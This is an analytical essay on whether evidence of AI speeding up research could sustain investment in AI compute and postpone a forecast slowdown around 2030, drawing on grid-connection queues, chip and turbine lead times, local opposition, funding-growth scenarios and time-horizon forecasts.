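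Grid connections are a particular problem because data centres share the queue with everyone else. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a connection worldwide. In November 2026, the agency warned in its yearly outlook that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). The outlook also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) concludes that power grids are now a tighter limit than chips.

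The IEA's forecasts offer a rough test of the fifth premise. In 2025, the agency expected data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. It raised this to 950 in its 2026 report on AI and to about 1,000 in November, assuming governments keep to their stated policies (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)). The hyperscalers' capital expenditure roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the forecast for 2030 rose by only about 6%. The agency attributes this to bottlenecks, which make faster growth before 2030 less likely, although it sees room for higher growth afterwards.

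This is a forecast, and the agency may already have expected much of the extra spending in 2025. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast faster growth, with AI's energy demand rising 60% a year, or more than tenfold in five years. The actual increase in 2025 was 50%, closer to Epoch AI's figure. If chips' computation per watt keeps growing 1.4x a year, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.7x a year on the IEA's forecast and 2.2x on Epoch AI's. Both are well below the threefold growth of 2025.

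Extra money can probably ease power shortages faster than chip shortages. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that power infrastructure makes up only about 5% of the cost of an AI site, so paying double for it would raise the total cost by only about 5%. Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity demand, so most transformers and turbines go to other buyers, many of whom AI companies can outbid. For AI chips, the other bidders are mostly AI companies too, so a higher bid mainly decides which of them gets the chips.

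Developers can also move to places with more power, but only a few countries have enough. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Within the United States, companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer rules.

### Local opposition

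Opposition from residents has become another obstacle, mostly because they worry about electricity prices and the environment. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

OpenAI and SoftBank are building one site of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project in Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned further data centres. Residents also oppose the project's Michigan site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Even so, construction has begun across the United States, with enough time left to finish the project by 2029.

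The amount of capacity that opposition has already prevented is hard to estimate. Sightline lists opposition as one cause of delay, alongside shortages of power and grid equipment, and many projects probably face several of these at once. A cancelled plan also doesn't always mean lost capacity. When OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, Microsoft took the space, which Epoch AI expects to hold the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by November 2027.

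A single year of strong local opposition would do little damage. UBS considered 30% of US capacity at risk for 2028. If the world's AI compute were doubling every year and opposition removed that share of one year's worldwide additions, the total would be about three months behind schedule. Bans that spread from year to year would be far more serious. Surveys cited by the IEA find that people also worry about AI's effect on jobs, so clear evidence that AI can automate research might both attract investors and strengthen local opposition.

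### If convincing evidence arrives in 2027

Suppose that in mid-2027 a lab publishes results that persuade most investors that AI is speeding up research a great deal. Companies then need about six months to arrange finance and contracts, and they place their orders at the end of the year. With the lead times above, the new capacity would be ready on these dates:

| Ordered at the end of 2027 | Ready |
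|---|---|
| Chips from existing production | Mid-2028 |
| High-end memory | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Ordinary data centres | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Upgrades to chip factories | Late 2029 |
| Very large sites and power plants | Late 2029 to late 2030 |
| Transformers | Late 2029 to late 2030 |
| New chip factories | Late 2031 to late 2032 |
| Gas turbines | Late 2032 |

By the end of 2029, investment prompted by the evidence could have paid for more data centres and shifted chips towards the highest bidders. It could hardly have increased the world's supply of chips, because the upgraded factories would only just have started production. If chips are idle at that point for lack of buildings or power, the new data centres would still let companies use them sooner.

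By the end of 2031, the upgraded factories would have produced extra chips for about two years, and the large sites and transformers needed to run them would be ready. New factories would start to contribute in 2032 and 2033.

The size of the effect depends on how much companies order. Suppose upgrades raise yearly chip output by 20% from 2030, and new factories bring the increase to 50% from 2033. Suppose also that half of all AI compute at the end of 2027 is less than a year old, that yearly additions would otherwise grow 1.56x a year, as in the supply-based estimate of chip output, and that companies retire no chips. Compared with a world without the extra orders, there would be no more compute at the end of 2029, about 12% more at the end of 2031 and about 28% more at the end of 2033.

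Where new factories are the limit, evidence of research automation from 2027 can add almost no compute before 2030. A factory that opens in 2030 had to be ordered in 2025 or 2026, when the evidence was much weaker. The 2027 evidence can still raise growth in the early 2030s, but only if it convinces people for more than a year, because whoever orders a factory in 2027 has to believe that customers will still want its chips well after 2032.

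### Ways to shorten the wait

Companies can build data centres before demand is proven, and there is good evidence that this works. Lenders supported Anthropic's data centres early, and Axios reports that developers who secured power and equipment early are now opening capacity quickly.

AI companies' suppliers of transformers, turbines and memory are wary of adding much capacity. *The IEA Weighs in* expects them to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Their caution makes sense, because a turbine factory that opens after the boom has ended could stand idle for years. AI companies could take on some of this risk by paying in advance. Otherwise, news about research automation has to persuade these manufacturers to invest too, and they gain less from an AI success than a lab's shareholders do.

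Sites can also generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of planned projects in the United States, but only about a fifth have started land clearing or construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is several times the capacity that opened in 2025, but a site that needs one gigawatt must install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators for a reliable supply. Turbine orders also rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site power is generally faster than waiting for the grid.

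A data centre can often connect to the grid sooner if it accepts a flexible connection, which means agreeing to use less power at busy times, for example by running on batteries. The IEA calculates that flexible connections and better grid technology could, in the near term, make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect. This estimate depends on regulators changing their rules, and it covers all kinds of projects, so data centres would get only part of the benefit.

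The fastest option is for a lab to use more of its existing chips for training. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for one to two years after growth in a lab's total compute has slowed. If total compute grows 2.2x a year and the largest training run grows 5x, the run's share has to rise about 2.3x a year. A run that starts with a fifth of the lab's chips would need all of them within two years, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Long before that, the lab would have too few chips left for experiments and paying customers. A lab can do this without help from suppliers or lenders, but it only postpones the slowdown in training and doesn't add to the world's compute.

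AI might also shorten construction by improving designs and preparing permit applications, and robots might do some of the building. Epoch AI calls both ideas very speculative and doesn't measure either. Better planning alone would not save enough time to help with a slowdown around 2030, because a new chip factory would still take about three years to build even if AI removed every delay before construction. A factory ordered at the end of 2027 would then open at the end of 2030.

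## How far the slowdown could be postponed

By Nesov's first estimate, one leading training system would cost about $900 billion in 2030, and the cost would keep rising about 2.45x a year. Staying on trend would take a $2.2 trillion system in 2031, a $5.4 trillion system in 2032 and a $13 trillion system in 2033. The world now produces about $115 trillion a year. If that grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the 2033 system would cost about 8% of that year's world output.

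Doubling the amount that investors will pay for one system therefore postpones the compute saturation point by only about nine months (ln 2 / ln 2.45 ≈ 0.77 years). A lower starting cost mostly delays the dates. Nesov's newer projection implies a $350 billion system in 2030, growing to about $860 billion in 2031, so systems would reach the same costs roughly a year later.

### Adding up the premises

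Multiplying the earlier estimates gives a rough total. Suppose AI help makes capability rise a quarter faster, as a gain of 3% per ECI point would, which adds about 15% to the AI industry's revenue each year. If companies raise their planned investment in proportion every year from 2027 to 2030, they will pay 1.75 times as much for a training system in 2030 as they otherwise would. Suppose investors also raise their estimate of the chance of another AI boom from 4% to 15%, which increases the amount companies will pay by another 15% under the Wachters' formula. Together, the two effects double the limit on what companies will pay for a training system and postpone the slowdown by nine months.

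This assumes that suppliers can deliver whatever companies order. In the earlier example with lead times, convincing evidence in mid-2027 led to 12% more compute at the end of 2031 and 28% more at the end of 2033. At the growth rates in that example, compute would be about three months ahead of schedule in 2031 and six months in 2033. The evidence on research gains therefore points to a postponement of roughly three to nine months.

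The upper end is generous, because it also assumes that investment rises one for one with revenue and that lenders supply all the money. If the research gain were instead fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and compute did not limit research, revenue relative to a world without AI help would at least double each year. By 2030, that would raise the limit 16-fold and in theory postpone the slowdown by three years. But a single system would then cost $14 trillion, a tenth of world output, and other limits would stop companies long before that.

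### Slower growth in funding

Funding may also keep growing after 2030, but more slowly. The table below starts from the $900 billion system and assumes price-performance improves 1.5x a year.

| Yearly growth in funding | Yearly growth in compute | Years to grow tenfold | Compute in 2035 (2030 = 1) | Cost of one system in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5x | 5.7 | 8 | $0.9 trillion |
| 50% | 2.25x | 2.8 | 58 | $6.8 trillion |
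| 100% | 3x | 2.1 | 243 | $29 trillion |
| 145% (old trend) | 3.7x | 1.8 | 670 | $79 trillion |

If funding grew 50% a year, the slowdown would be much milder, since compute would grow tenfold in half the time it takes with flat funding. But even if funding doubled every year, compute in 2035 would be only about a third of what the old trend would give, and one system would cost about 16% of world output.

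In the long run, a ceiling on spending matters more than how fast companies reach it. Suppose one system can never cost more than 5% of a year's world output. Costs would reach that ceiling in mid-2032 on the old trend, in early 2033 if funding doubled each year, and around the end of 2035 if it grew by 50% a year. By 2036, compute would be about 120 times its 2030 level in all three cases, compared with 11 times if funding stayed flat. Encouraging research results that only made companies spend sooner would therefore have no lasting effect on compute.

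The apparent size of the slowdown also depends on the trend used for comparison. Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI argued in a 2025 podcast that part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Companies have little reason to lengthen runs much further, because they want to release products quickly and a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Without the contribution from longer runs, Sevilla and Edelman expected training compute to grow 2.5x to 3x a year. Compared with this lower trend, funding growth of 70% to 100% a year would mean no slowdown.

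Analysts expect much weaker growth than that, and sooner. According to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, the consensus is that hyperscalers' capital expenditure will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion by 2030. That is 19% a year, enough for the compute they buy to grow about 1.8x a year. A $900 billion training system would cost almost half of their combined 2030 budgets.

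央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) reports several banks' forecasts. JPMorgan expects AI capital expenditure to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then stop growing or almost stop by early 2028. It also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data centres from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, so spending would stay near its 2027 level. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow 12% in 2028.

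If these banks are right, funding growth will slow about two years before Nesov's 2030 date. Research gains would then have to restart spending growth rather than prolong it, which is harder because companies and lenders would already have cut their plans.

### What a year of postponement is worth

The value of a postponement depends on how much AI progress relies on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this using METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

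Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a lab's research compute, then in the long run:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here r is again the return to research, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, they infer that γ is constant. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

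The test used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. In both families, the horizon rose with compute at a similar and fairly constant rate over about four orders of magnitude. The largest models fell slightly below this trend. If that levelling off is real, progress will need even more compute, and a slowdown will cause longer delays.

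The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

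The same reasoning gives the value of postponing the slowdown. If compute growth fell from 3.7x to 1.5x a year, the horizon would double about every 22 months instead of every seven. An extra year at the old rate would achieve as much as 3.2 years at the new one, so a one-year postponement would bring every later milestone forward by about 2.2 years. A nine-month postponement would bring them forward by about 20 months, and a three-month postponement by about seven. These gains shrink if funding keeps growing after the slowdown. If funding grows 50% a year, a one-year postponement brings later milestones forward by only about seven months.

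The dates already look too late. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have 50% time horizons of years to decades on difficult software tasks whose results are easy to check. A slowdown cannot delay milestones that AI has already passed, so it will mainly delay progress on harder work, especially work whose results are difficult to check.

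Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute alone limits research, so extra work by people or AI cannot speed it up. This rules out a self-sustaining software feedback loop. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But assuming that only compute matters also rules out the first premise of the investment argument. If compute were the only limit, postponing the slowdown would be very valuable, but research automation would do little to postpone it.

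### When AI also does the research

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents an eight-parameter model in which AI labour speeds up research. Research output depends on compute and human labour, and people work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. As AI takes over tasks, the same number of people can do more of what remains. The share of automated tasks rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

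The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa describes this as the result of current trends, although his inputs already include a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, then gradually slows to 1.25x a year by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.

Kwa published no run with a sharper slowdown, but his equations allow a rough estimate. With each parameter in the middle of its range, cutting compute growth to 1.5x a year from 2030 delays 99% automation by only about a year, because AI already does about 94% of the tasks by the start of 2030. The delay would be longer if progress before 2030 were slower than Kwa assumes. He starts with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate about threefold. He also calls his parameter values educated guesses and says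 the project took about 15 hours.

Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. By a wall, he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and labs run out of new ways to turn resources into better models. A funding slowdown would meet only the first condition.

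The model that AI Futures (2025) published in December 2025 also includes both effects, with limits on chips, investment and hiring slowing capability growth and research automation speeding it up. One of its developers estimated that coding would be fully automated in mid-2032, with a one in ten chance that this happens after 2085. In some simulations, AI eventually cannot keep improving its own algorithms without more compute. Postponing the slowdown would matter much more in those simulations than in ones where software keeps improving quickly on existing chips.

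The investment argument therefore matters most if research needs more compute but AI labour can still speed it up.

### The loop in reverse

The economic feedback loop can also work in reverse. If models disappoint, customers spend less and investors lower their expectations. Labs then buy less compute, which makes the next models less impressive. Halving the amount that investors will pay for a system brings the slowdown forward by nine months, the same length of time that doubling it would delay the slowdown.

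Long contracts would delay the slowdown. Companies would still receive chips and buildings they had ordered one to three years earlier, so compute could keep growing for some time after spending fell. Better chips would also delay it. If price-performance improves 1.5x a year, spending has to fall by more than a third in a year before companies buy less compute than the year before.

Lenders have already shown some reluctance. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. Monthly totals can vary widely, however, and JPMorgan expects the largest AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that S&P expects weaker borrowers to pay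 more and lose access to credit first, but does not expect credit to become unavailable overall.

The research firm TS Lombard thinks the boom will probably end in early 2028, and that slower growth in spending would be enough to end it. 董 reports in *AI崩盘终极推演* that the firm estimates about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly loss-making AI start-ups funded by venture capital. If so, investors fund the labs both directly and through the labs' customers. A loss of investor confidence would then reduce the labs' funding and sales at the same time, and they might be unable to pay for the data centres they have rented. TS Lombard expects the hyperscalers to survive, but expects many AI developers and companies that rent out chips to default.

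A general recession could make matters worse, but economists expect only a mild effect. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) points out that the United States imports much of its AI equipment, so a fall in investment would also reduce imports, which would soften the effect on GDP. Falling share prices would reduce consumer spending, though probably not by enough to make the economy shrink. Todd notes that AI progress would slow a lot if investment in compute fell and stayed low, and that a crash in share prices would not necessarily cause this.

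Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* describes a longer retrenchment that could follow if new training methods fail to produce general skills and AI falls short of crucial capabilities by about 2030. He pictures cuts in the early 2030s that would bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, followed by faster growth from a lower base. He doesn't consider this the most likely future, but can't rule it out.

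The speed of the recovery matters more than the depth of the fall. Suppose funding halves in 2031 and then grows 50% a year. A system built in 2031 would have a quarter less compute than one built in 2030. A system built in 2033 would have 3.8 times as much as the 2030 system, compared with 3.4 times if funding had stayed flat. A crash would be far more damaging if investors stayed away for a decade, as some did after the telecommunications boom.

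*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that a bubble could leave 2031 models with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have. Labs could make up that loss in about ten months at the old growth rate, but it would take almost three years at 1.5x a year.

A legal halt could stop even companies that still had willing investors. If a law banned large training runs for a year but allowed construction, labs would lose time but could train on more chips afterwards. A ban on construction would leave them without those extra chips. Either ban would also make investors worry about further bans. Convincing evidence of research automation could itself prompt such a law.

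### Two sequences of events

Nesov has also described the optimistic case, in which agents become reliable enough to automate AI research, and revenue and investment keep rising in the years before that instead of stalling at about $100 billion per training system. He thought nobody, including people at the leading companies, could yet know whether such agents would arrive in 2026–2027 or several years later.

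The simplest test is whether AI companies' revenue grows enough to justify their spending. TS Lombard says this will require yearly revenue of $2.5–3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times the current level. Capital Economics puts the necessary rise at tenfold (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). To rise 14-fold from the $177 billion that businesses now spend on AI, revenue would have to almost double every year, to about $340 billion in autumn 2027, $660 billion in 2028, $1.3 trillion in 2029 and $2.5 trillion in 2030.

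Sceptics think rapid revenue growth usually fades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites the internet as the main precedent. Internet companies doubled their combined revenue every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. Erdil expected AI revenue growth to fall by around 30% with each doubling. He also thought AI would speed up its own progress only after it had automated much of the economy, which would be too late to prevent a slowdown around 2030.

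Fading growth would not necessarily cause a crash. If AI revenue now triples each year and its growth rate falls by 30% with every doubling, revenue would still rise tenfold by early 2030, which meets Capital Economics' requirement. Revenue would reach TS Lombard's $2.5 trillion in early 2031, about a year late. Companies with plenty of cash could wait that long, but heavily indebted ones might not be able to.

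The sceptical column below mostly follows the forecasts of Capital Economics and TS Lombard for 2027 and 2028, and Nesov's retrenchment after that.

| Date | Research gains sustain investment | Investment turns down |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Business spending on AI reaches $340 billion by autumn, and uses other than coding grow as fast as coding | Business spending on AI falls well short of $340 billion, and weaker borrowers cannot refinance |
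| Early 2028 | Hyperscalers plan to spend at least 50% more than in 2027, and chip makers order new factories | Hyperscalers' quarterly spending stops growing |
| Late 2028 | Business spending on AI passes $660 billion | Yearly capital expenditure falls about 10%, chip rental prices drop, and a large chip-rental company or AI lab defaults |
| 2029 | Upgraded factories begin to raise chip output | Chip makers postpone new factories, and labs train on systems they already own |
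| 2030 | AI revenue reaches $2.5 trillion, and a lab builds a training system for several hundred billion dollars | The largest new training system costs no more than the largest of 2028 |
| 2031–2033 | New factories open, and compute still grows more than 2x a year | AI companies merge or go bankrupt, and survivors buy data centres cheaply before investment recovers |

The outcome could combine parts of both columns. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 but AI use to keep spreading, with enough new capacity to support it. Labs' sales would then grow while their compute growth slowed.

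The hyperscalers' budgets for 2028 will probably be the earliest clear sign of which way investment is heading. These companies gave their first hints about 2027 in October 2026, so their first hints about 2028 should come in October 2027.
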